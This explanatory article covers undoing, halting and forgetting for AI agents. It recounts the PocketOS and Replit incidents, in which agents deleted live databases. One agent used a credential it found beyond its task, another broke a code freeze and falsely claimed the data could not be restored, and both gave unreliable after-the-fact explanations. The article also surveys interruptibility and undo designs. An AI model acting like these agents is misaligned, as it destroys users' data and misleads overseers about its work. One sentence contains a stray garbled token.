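# AI agents that act on their own: undoing their actions, halting them mid-task and deleting what they have learned

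## What an AI agent is, and what halting and undoing mean

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between them. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, uses some of that text to run commands on a computer, edit files, send emails, and make bookings and payments. Companies now sell agents that write software, operate a web browser or compile research reports.

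AI agents change things outside the conversation, which raises practical questions. Can people undo what an agent has done? Can they halt it mid-task without leaving a worse mess than if it had finished? Can an organisation remove personal data that the model absorbed in training or that the agent stored for later tasks? The answers depend on how agents work and on the distinction between stopping an agent and reversing its actions, which everyday speech tends to blur.

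### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a meeting for five people. The harness first assembles a text for the model containing the request, standing instructions, and a list of available tools, such as one that reads calendars and one that sends invitations. The model processes this text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to act through other software. The call names the tool and gives the details, for example an invitation to one colleague for Tuesday at ten.

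The model cannot send the invitation itself. The harness picks the tool call out of the model's output, checks it against any rules its builders have set, and then runs it, refuses it or asks a person. Running the call sends the invitation. The harness adds the result, a confirmation or an error message, to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which produces the next tool call. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer, when the run reaches a limit on time or text, or when somebody halts it.

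A person reads a chatbot's advice before acting on it, so they have a chance to notice a mistake, even if they sometimes miss it. An agent can act on a mistake before anyone sees it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, where a chatbot could only have suggested one, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

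### Why many steps matter

Agents chain many such cycles together, so small error rates add up quickly. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance that every step succeeds drops just below 50% at 69 steps and to about 37% at 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 100 steps without a failure 90% of the time, an agent would need to fail only about once in 950 steps.

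*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single one. Shavit and colleagues write that a company can test an agent on each subtask separately and still not know whether it will carry them out reliably in sequence.

Real errors are correlated, though. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. So failures cluster on particular tasks, and running the agent again on a task it cannot do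 is unlikely to help. An early error can also cause later ones in the same run, because the false result stays in the text the model uses to produce its later tool calls.

Agents also sometimes correct their own mistakes. When a program fails its test, for example, the model receives the error message and can repair the fault with its next tool call. In Reflexion, a method introduced by Shinn and colleagues in 2023, the agent criticises its own output after finishing a task and tries again. The 37% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast for any actual agent. But a second attempt fully repairs a mistake only if the first had no lasting effects. Rewriting a faulty paragraph is enough to fix it, but repeating a faulty payment correctly does not bring back the money that has already left the account.

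### How long the tasks have become

METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, run agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agents' success to the human duration. The 50% time horizon is the duration at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in a paper in March 2025. A later version of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimates the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

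By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. On November 20, 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The headline figure comes from press coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

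A horizon of a week describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a person, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison resembles a new hire or a contractor without background knowledge. Most of the tasks behind METR's earlier figures came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had success criteria that a program can check. On tasks at its 50% horizon, an agent is as likely to fail as to succeed.

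The update added more open-ended work, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Results from everyday work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

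Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data from inside companies as evidence that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice, and argues that the gap is growing. He has a good case about what agents can do now, since a work week is about ten times longer than the tasks on which OpenAI's agents still fail more often than not. But the comparison is loose, because the tasks and the scoring differ, and OpenAI's own success rates at least doubled in seven months. The dispute matters less for halting and undoing, because even on the lower figures, people hand agents hours of work at a time and agents fail at a large share of it.

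### How much the user sees and controls

How soon anyone notices a failure depends on the role the agent's design gives the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It sorts agents into five levels by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | How the user can step in |
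|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The user approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out parts of the task | The user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for preferences and feedback | The user can pause it, request changes and let it continue |
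| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | The user grants or refuses what the agent asks for |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its activity logs | The user has only an emergency off-switch |

The essay treats the level of autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every action. Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm, while an agent with many tools may constantly ask for feedback.

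Oversight can be weaker in practice than it appears in the table. At level 4, a user who sees one request after another may start to approve them without reading, a problem that Shavit and colleagues also raise. At level 5, the user can respond to even a small mistake only by shutting the agent off. The essay leaves open how to design that off-switch, and what monitoring the user would need to know when to press it.

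### The agent's record and the world state

During a task, an agent builds up a record of the request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The world state is everything outside the agent that its actions can change. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) base their account of undoing on this distinction. They call the record the "epistemic state" and point out that software can always roll it back by cutting the text off at an earlier point. The world state can be rolled back only in part, depending on what the agent did to it.

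Restoring only the agent's record can leave things worse than before. In the meeting example, suppose two of the five invitations have gone out when somebody restores the record to a checkpoint, a copy saved before the first invitation was sent. The two invitations are still in the recipients' inboxes, but the record no longer contains them, so the agent may well send them again when it resumes.

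Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world state:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the world state unchanged, so there is nothing to undo. Reading a calendar is one.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse: for an action *a* there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that doing one and then the other amounts to doing nothing. An agent that creates a draft file can delete it.
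- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a compensating action can bring about an acceptable state. An agent that has booked a ticket can cancel it for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions allow no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of a family's photographs belongs here.

The name of the idempotent class can mislead. In computing, an action is usually called "idempotent" if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an alarm clock for seven is idempotent in that sense, yet it changes the clock. The formula that Zhai and colleagues give expresses only this property, but their definition in words, which is the one that matters for undoing, also requires that nothing outside changes.

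An action's class also depends on its circumstances. Deleting data, for example, may be reversible, but only if there is a backup. Experts classify some common actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sending communications as irreversible, along with financial transactions and data deletion. The stricter label seems safer when the message contains a secret, because the recipient has still read the secret even if the agent sends a correction.

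Zhai and colleagues use the four classes to measure how forgiving a task is. Their reversibility ratio is the number of idempotent and reversible tools available for the task, divided by the total number of tools. An agent with six tools for searching and drafting and two for booking and paying has a ratio of 6/8, or 0.75. The ratio is useful for planning because it is known before the agent starts, but it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine search tools and one payment tool has a high ratio of 0.9 even if it makes a thousand payments.

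The main claim is better supported than the ratio. If an agent has performed a compensable action that the user no longer wants, compensating for it leaves somebody with a loss. If the action is irreversible, the user's new wishes cannot be fully met. A more capable model does not change this, although software built on the four classes can keep the loss small.

### Pause, shutdown and revocation

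A halt is any interruption of a running agent. People use several words for halting interchangeably, but methods of halting differ in what they leave behind.

A pause keeps the agent's record, so work can resume from the same point. In the meeting example, an agent paused after two invitations can resume with the third. The record may be out of date by then, for example if one of the two guests has declined.

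A shutdown ends an agent's run and prevents it from resuming. Whoever takes over the task must find out what the agent had already done, which is hard without a separate log of its actions. Shavit and colleagues recommend that companies give users such a log.

Revocation withdraws the passwords, keys or network access the agent uses to act. The agent may keep running, but its calls to the blocked service fail. If the user revokes only its access to the calendar, it can still send email.

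All of these prevent future actions but do not undo past ones. After a pause, a shutdown or a revocation, the two guests still have their invitations and the other three people have none. A payment order that reached the bank a second before the halt may still go through. Undoing takes further actions, such as withdrawing the invitations, and those require a working tool and a record of what to reverse. Revocation can make this harder, because an agent without access to the calendar cannot cancel the meeting, so a person or another program must do it.

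The moment of the halt therefore matters. If the agent stops before sending the first invitation, there is nothing to clean up. If it stops after the fifth, the user has a complete meeting to keep or cancel. If it stops in between, it leaves a half-finished arrangement that nobody intended. Engineers say a halted system is in a safe state when it causes no further harm, and an agent halted mid-task is not necessarily in one. Shavit and colleagues mention an extreme case in which a malfunctioning agent is still helping in a life-threatening emergency, and shutting it down may do more harm than good.

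### What OpenAI's researchers asked for in 2023

In an early white paper, Shavit and colleagues call the ability to turn an agent off interruptibility. They describe it as a crude but critical backstop and suggest that the companies that run agents could be required to guarantee it, an idea that has since been written into law. A user should be able to start a graceful shutdown at any time, either for one category of actions, for example by revoking financial credentials, or for the whole agent.

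To deal with half-finished work, they propose that an agent prepare a fallback before it acts. In their example of the five-person meeting, the agent would set up a script before sending invitations. If the agent stopped, the script would notify the guests already invited that the meeting may not take place. The script is a compensating action, and it runs even if the agent crashes.

The agent should also be unable to block or tamper with a shutdown. One suggestion is for developers to make shutting down gracefully on request a primary goal, above the agent's other goals, though this may be infeasible in emergencies. The user should also be able to stop any further agents that the agent has started. To keep agents from running on unnoticed, companies could have them time out periodically until a human reviews and reauthorises them.

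Shavit and colleagues want others besides the user to be able to shut an agent down, particularly the company that runs it and the data centre operator, because the user may be unable or unwilling to act. They also consider automatic shutdowns when signs of risk cross a threshold, like the circuit breakers that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far.

Shavit and colleagues offer all this as suggestions, with open questions attached. The fallback is probably the hardest part to provide. A script can notify two guests, but bringing an agent's actions to an orderly stop partway through takes more work as the sequence grows more complex. The researchers concede that in some cases the fallback might itself need an agent to carry it out.

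## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it had not prepared a fallback. The agent was Cursor, a tool for writing software, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its database storage from Railway, a cloud company. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and Railway have both published accounts, which agree on what the agent did but differ on where to place the blame.

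### From a login problem to a deleted database

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of rented storage that works like a hard disk.

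To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that proves to Railway that the sender of a command has permission. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which by Crane's account took nine seconds. The deletion removed the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

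Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane's account, posted on X on Saturday, April 25, puts it on the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give Friday, April 24. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (ABC News, 2026) gives Saturday, and an AI-generated summary by the OECD appears under April 27. Friday fits the other details in Crane's post, which calls April 23 "the day before our incident" and describes rental customers arriving on Saturday morning to find no record of their bookings.

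The newest backup Crane could find at that point was three months old, so PocketOS went back to work without the reservations and sign-ups made since then. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on charging some newer customers who were no longer in the PocketOS database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

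According to Leib, Crane wrote on Sunday, April 26, that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had recovered the data within 30 minutes of learning of the deletion. Cooper confirmed the 30 minutes but counted them from when he and Crane connected. Crane had alerted him publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the two days was spent reaching someone who could recover the data.

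The recovery seems to have been complete. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored it "apparently in full". No outsider seems to have checked, but Crane confirmed the recovery a day after publicly attacking Railway. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups, though he does not say outright that PocketOS's data came from them. He adds that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen.

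### One command, several outcomes

Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but only if they deleted it through the dashboard on its website. Deletions through the API took effect immediately.

Abdelwahab describes the delay in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the incident. When a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway's software checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels before then, the software restores the volume. Otherwise it erases the data permanently. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called an old part of the API that lacked this delay.

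A customer had run into the same gap eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported using the same API command to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picking the one with the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Nobody in the thread mentioned the disaster backups. If Railway had one for this customer too, the data may have been recoverable, and the two cases differed in how far up the company the request got. The thread also shows that a destructive command with no delay is dangerous when a person uses it.

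After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on May 1, says that a volume deleted through the API now also stays recoverable for 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, Railway delays the deletion of the backups as well.

Other services handle deletion differently. Akamai's *Delete a volume* documents the equivalent command for its Linode cloud service, and ScyllaDB, which runs a cloud database, has announced a new rule for the backups of deleted databases. Even on Railway, the delay does not cover every way to lose data. In early May, a customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a command inside the database had erased its contents.

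| What somebody deletes | What happens |
|---|---|
| A Railway volume, through the dashboard | The data stays recoverable for 48 hours |
| A Railway volume, through the API, before the change | The data goes at once, along with the volume's backups |
| A Railway volume, through the API, after the change | The data stays recoverable for 48 hours |
| The contents of a database on Railway, by a command inside the database | The data goes at once; only backups the customer has set up can restore it |
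| A Linode volume, through the API | The data goes at once, and the deletion "cannot be undone" |
| A ScyllaDB Cloud cluster (a group of servers holding one database) | The backups remain for one day by default, or up to 60 days if the customer chooses |

In the May case the volume was intact and working, so Railway had no deletion to cancel. The customer accepted this but replied that Railway's article about PocketOS had arguably made the protection sound wider than it is. An agent with a database's password can still empty the database this way.

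In Zhai and colleagues' scheme, the class of an action depends on the system that receives it. The request the agent sent on April 24 was irreversible as far as the agent could tell, but the same request would have been reversible a week later. The command itself did not show whether it could be undone, but a copy of Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* from ten days before the incident warns that the command will "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

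Nine seconds also left no time for a person to step in. Someone watching the agent might have halted it while it was looking for a token, if they had recognised the search as a warning sign. Once it had sent the request, halting Cursor would have changed nothing, because the deletion was running on Railway's computers. A 48-hour delay gives people time to intervene, even if the agent has already finished and closed.

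The 48-hour delay can be too short. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but a company that checks neither its systems nor its email over the weekend would lose data deleted on a Friday afternoon, because the delay would end on Sunday afternoon. The delay can also cause problems for people who delete data on purpose. One Railway user, posting anonymously in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, could not set up a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit.

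### Which safeguards would have prevented the deletion

The delay would have made the deletion recoverable without preventing it. The other weaknesses that Crane and Railway describe also differ in this respect.

Crane had put explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. The model receives such rules only as text, so they make a forbidden action less likely but cannot block a tool call. The agent later quoted an instruction never to guess, which it said it had broken, and a rule against destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. The second rule did not cover the deletion, because the agent deleted the volume without using git, a program that tracks versions of code. A rule against all deletions might have prevented this one, but the agent could still have broken it.

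Crane says Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but they did not stop this command. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

A token with narrower permissions would have been a stronger safeguard. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program has only the permissions its task requires. If the token had only allowed the agent to manage domains, Railway would have refused the same request. Crane complains that every Railway token gives complete access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make clear which one to choose and led users towards more access than they needed.

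Both have a point. Railway's guide to securing a live project lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one environment within one project. A token limited to the staging environment should not have worked on the live database. But these limits don't restrict what a token can do in the environments it covers. If PocketOS had created a token to manage domains in the live environment, the agent could probably still have used it to delete the live database.

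That gap remained months later, when dimau asked on Railway's support forum for a token that would let an agent read data but not change it (*Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). The accepted answer was that Railway has no such token. It recommended instructing the agent to ask before any destructive action, the kind of safeguard that had failed PocketOS.

*Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), from September, describes a limit that Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for businesses, has built specifically for agents. An agent acting on a user's behalf gets only the permissions that both the user's role and the limit allow. An administrator could therefore let an employee delete data but prevent the employee's agent from doing so. The limit applies only while an agent is active, so Snowflake's software has to recognise when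 it is dealing with one. In April, by contrast, Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from an ordinary script.

Whether a confirmation step would have prevented the deletion depends on who has to confirm. Crane wants a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so the first suggestion does not meet his requirement. Requiring approval through a channel the agent could not access would have prevented the deletion, unless the person approved without reading the request, a common problem with approval prompts. Railway chose to delay API deletions instead of adding a confirmation. One advantage of a delay is that automated scripts keep working when nobody is present to confirm.

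Separate backups limit how much data is lost permanently, though they could not have prevented the deletion. A copy on the same volume helps if someone damages the data, but not if the volume is deleted. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to a widely used database program, still warned in October that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. It recommends exporting a copy on a schedule, storing it elsewhere and practising the restore to learn how long recovery takes and how old the recovered data will be. With a nightly export, PocketOS would have risked losing about a day's bookings and could have restored the rest without waiting for Railway.

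The copy also has to be stored where the agent's token can't access it. The guide suggests using either separate storage on Railway or storage run by another company. An agent with access to the whole Railway account might be able to delete a copy stored on Railway too.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months before the PocketOS case, an agent deleted a live database despite a much broader instruction. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a service for creating and hosting software. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

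The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent still had access to the database and ran a command that erased records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin he could not restore them. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a post on X and announced changes. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished application would not touch live data. It also started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without changing the code.

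These changes replace an instruction with a restriction in the software, and separating the databases would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss. It would not have been enough for PocketOS, where the agent was already working in a separate staging environment and reached the live data with a token it had found. Separation protects the live environment only if the agent also has no access to the credentials for it.

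### What the agents' confessions are worth

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, that it had neither checked this nor read Railway's documentation, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as an admission on the record, and headlines called it a confession. Replit's agent had given a similar reply, writing that it had panicked.

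Replies like these are weak evidence of why an agent acted. The model generates them afterwards, as it does any other output, from the text of the conversation, which by then includes the outcome and the user's question. Live Science makes this point and adds that earlier studies have found agents inclined to appease their users. A user who demands an explanation is therefore likely to get an apology, whatever the cause.

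Some of what the agent wrote is easy to check. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told it to delete a database, and both accounts reproduce the command it sent. But its claim to have violated every principle is exaggerated. If the agent guessed, as it wrote, it broke the instruction never to guess, but the git rule it also quoted did not cover deleting a volume. Its guess about the staging environment is a plausible explanation, and Abdelwahab also writes that agents often fail to tell staging from live systems, but neither account confirms that this happened here. In the Replit case, the agent's statement that Lemkin could not restore his data was false, and a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there.

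The harness's log of tool calls is better evidence, because it shows what the agent did and in what order. Any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion would also help, although it may not reflect everything that shaped the model's output. To find the cause, engineers could run the same task many times on a copy of the system and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rules or whether the token is present. Neither Crane nor Railway reports having tried this.

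## Software that undoes an agent's actions

Railway could restore the PocketOS database because it had kept a copy of the data. The people who build an agent's harness cannot count on every payment, booking or messaging service to do the same, so they have to prepare their own ways to undo the agent's actions. They borrow mostly from database engineering, where programmers have dealt with half-finished work for decades. A checkpoint saves a state to go back to, a transaction holds changes back until all of them are ready, and a saga pairs each step with another that offsets it.

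### A refund run halted partway

Suppose a shop has overcharged 40 customers. An agent must refund each customer €25 (€1,000 in total) and email them about it. For each customer, the agent asks a payment company to make the refund. Once the company confirms, the agent passes an email to a mail service and starts the next refund without waiting for the email to go out.

Somebody halts the agent after it has sent 16 emails and received confirmation of 17 refunds, totalling €425. The agent has also requested an 18th refund, but it is halted before the reply arrives. The shop has therefore paid out either €425 or €450, and it cannot tell which from its own computers.

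The request may never have arrived, or the payment company may have made the refund but its reply was lost. Sending the request again is right in the first case but pays customer 18 twice in the second. A more capable model would not help, because the agent's record does not show which happened.

To resume safely, the harness needs to write to an action log before and after each call. Before the call, it records what the agent is about to do, for whom and for how much. Afterwards, it records the reply. A call with only the first entry is in doubt, because it may or may not have gone through. If the harness wrote to the log only after each reply, the log would contain no trace of the 18th refund, and the agent would request it again as if for the first time.

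The harness also needs to send a unique key with each refund request, such as "overcharge-customer-18". This is called an idempotency key. The payment company stores the key with the result, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result instead of paying twice. The harness should derive the key from the task and the customer and save it in the log, so that it stays the same on every retry. If the model made up a new key for each attempt, the company would treat the retry as a new refund. The company must also support such keys. If it deletes them after a while, an agent that resumes much later has to check whether the refund went through before retrying.

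| Customers | What the log shows | To finish the task | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | Refund and email confirmed | Nothing | Ask each for €25 back and send a correction |
| 17 | Refund confirmed, no email | Send the email | Ask for €25 back and explain why |
| 18 | Refund requested, no reply | Repeat the request with the same key, then send the email | Look the refund up; if it went through, proceed as for customer 17 |
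| 19–40 | Nothing | Refund and email each one | Nothing |

Finishing the task is almost mechanical, but undoing it is harder, even for customer 18. Repeating the request would be a mistake when undoing the task, because if the first request never arrived, the second would make the payment. The shop can recover the other refunds only by charging the customers again or asking them to pay, and some may refuse. It cannot undo the emails that customers have already read.

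### Checkpoints

A checkpoint can restore only what somebody has copied. The shop can copy the agent's record and its own files and databases, but not the payment company's accounts or the customers' inboxes. If it restores only the agent's record to the start of the run, the agent begins again with customer 1. The keys keep the payment company from paying the first 17 customers twice, but if the mail service has no such keys, 16 people get a second email. If the shop also restores its own database, it loses every order that came in during the run. The shop therefore has to store the action log somewhere that no checkpoint restores. Saved copies also keep any personal data they contain, which makes later requests to delete that data harder to carry out.

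Checkpoints in commercial products may cover only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, saves the code before each change, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. When Anthropic introduced the feature in September 2025, it said that checkpoints cover the agent's own edits to files but not the user's edits or the effects of commands the agent runs. Such a checkpoint would not have restored the PocketOS database. Anthropic advised people to use version control alongside checkpoints.

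Restoring a saved copy can destroy other people's work, even if the copy is complete. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file, using four versions of the file. Restoring the saved file worked every time if nobody else had touched it, but if a second writer had since changed another paragraph, restoring the file erased that change every time. A第二 program restored the file only if nothing had changed since the agent's edit, so it kept the second writer's work but left the agent's edit in place. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's change. If both edits affected the same line, the merge program changed nothing, so a person would have to decide. The files were small and artificial, and the second writer never made changes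 during a restoration.

Restoring a checkpoint also erases what the agent has learned since it was saved, so the agent may repeat a mistake. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this by keeping notes that the restoration does not erase. Their software saves a checkpoint before every action. At intervals, or when the agent reports that it is stuck, a language model reviews the run and decides whether to go back. If so, the software looks for the latest checkpoint before the obstacle appeared, to keep as much finished work as possible. The notes contain the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. They omit claims about the current state, because the restoration may have made them false.

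Yu and colleagues compared this method with five others on simulated household chores, simulated science experiments, and general questions that require tools. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the method succeeded on 69.4% of tasks on average, while the best alternative, an agent with no recovery method, reached 62.9%. With two Qwen models, it beat the best alternative by about three percentage points.

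On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the agent reached 67.9% with neither notes nor checkpoints, 69.4% with checkpoints alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with the full method, so most of the gain came from combining the two. GA-Rollback, an earlier method that also restores previous states, reached 53.5%, well below the agent with neither. It restored a checkpoint about three times as often as the new method, which suggests that badly timed restorations can do more harm than the mistakes they are meant to repair.

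The researchers could restore these environments, including the files the agent had changed while answering the general questions. In the refund run, however, 17 customers would still have their money after any restoration, so the notes would have to keep that fact and mark it as something the checkpoint did not reverse.

### Transactions

A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A program makes the changes provisionally and then either commits them, which makes them permanent, or aborts, which discards them. In the strictest kind of transaction, nobody else sees the unfinished changes. If all 40 refunds were entries in a single database, the shop could put them in one transaction, and a halt after the 17th would discard all 17.

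The actual refund run involves a payment company and a mail service, and no single commit covers both. Two-phase commit is a method for committing changes across several systems. Each system first guarantees that it can make its change, then waits for a shared signal to go ahead. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) rejects this method for agents because it requires more coordination and can leave an agent blocked while the outcome is uncertain. If an agent worked for hours, every system involved might have to hold its provisional changes for hours too.

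The shop can still get part of the benefit by separating preparation from sending. The agent drafts all 40 refunds and their emails, a person checks them, and an ordinary program sends them. Halting the agent while it drafts leaves nothing to undo. Sending still takes 80 separate calls, so the shop still needs the log and the keys, but the model no longer makes any choices at that stage.

Even within a single database, a transaction helps only if the agent's tool keeps it open. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents change data in SQLite, a small, widely used database program. The tool committed each update before it returned an answer, so a later rollback command could not undo it. The test software could restore the old values because it had saved them beforehand.

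*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser kind of transaction to repair faults in cloud services. It assigns detection, diagnosis and repair to different agents and treats each attempted repair as a transaction of limited size. The system saves a checkpoint, carries out the repair and scores how serious the fault is. If the attempt has made things worse, an undo agent uses the system's list of executed commands to reverse the attempt, starting with the most recent command. The researchers call this rule "transactional non-regression", meaning that a failed attempt should not leave the service worse off than before.

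In tests on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of cloud faults, Chen and colleagues report a success rate at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents, across several models. They compared whole systems, so the figure does not show how much of the gain comes from the undo agent.

These repairs affect a running service at once, unlike the provisional changes in a database, so customers of a live service could run into a bad repair before the undo agent reverses it. The score also reflects only what the monitoring software measures. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud computing research, finds that evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test set-ups, with only one study from live operation.

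### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for long-running database work. The program splits the work into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately instead of waiting for a common commit, and pairs every step *T*ᵢ with a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ⱼ fails, the program runs *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁. It runs them in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, if a program has booked a flight and then a hotel for the night of arrival, it cancels the hotel first.

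The failed step needs no compensation, because each step is supposed to happen completely or not at all. But the 18th refund may have failed, or it may have succeeded without a reply, so the harness has to look it up before it can start compensating.

The shop must also decide how much work belongs to one saga. Suppose it treats the whole run as a single saga, and the refund to customer 18 fails because the customer has closed the account. Under the rule, the program must then take €25 back from 17 customers who were owed it. Forty small sagas, each with one refund and one email, fit the task better because a failure for one customer does not affect the others.

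Compensating actions also need more planning than simply reversing each step. If they run in reverse order, customer 16 receives a correction before the shop asks for the money back. Customer 17 never received the first email, so there is nothing to correct, and unless somebody had planned for this case, the shop would ask for €25 without explanation.

Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, adapts the pattern for groups of agents. For each step, it records the inputs and outputs, the model's stated reasons and the compensating action. It also keeps a graph of which steps depend on which, and uses it after a failure to find the steps that need compensation. In the refund run, the email to customer 5 depends only on the refund to customer 5, so the graph would divide the run into 40 independent parts. Separate agents check the results, because models are unreliable at finding their own errors.

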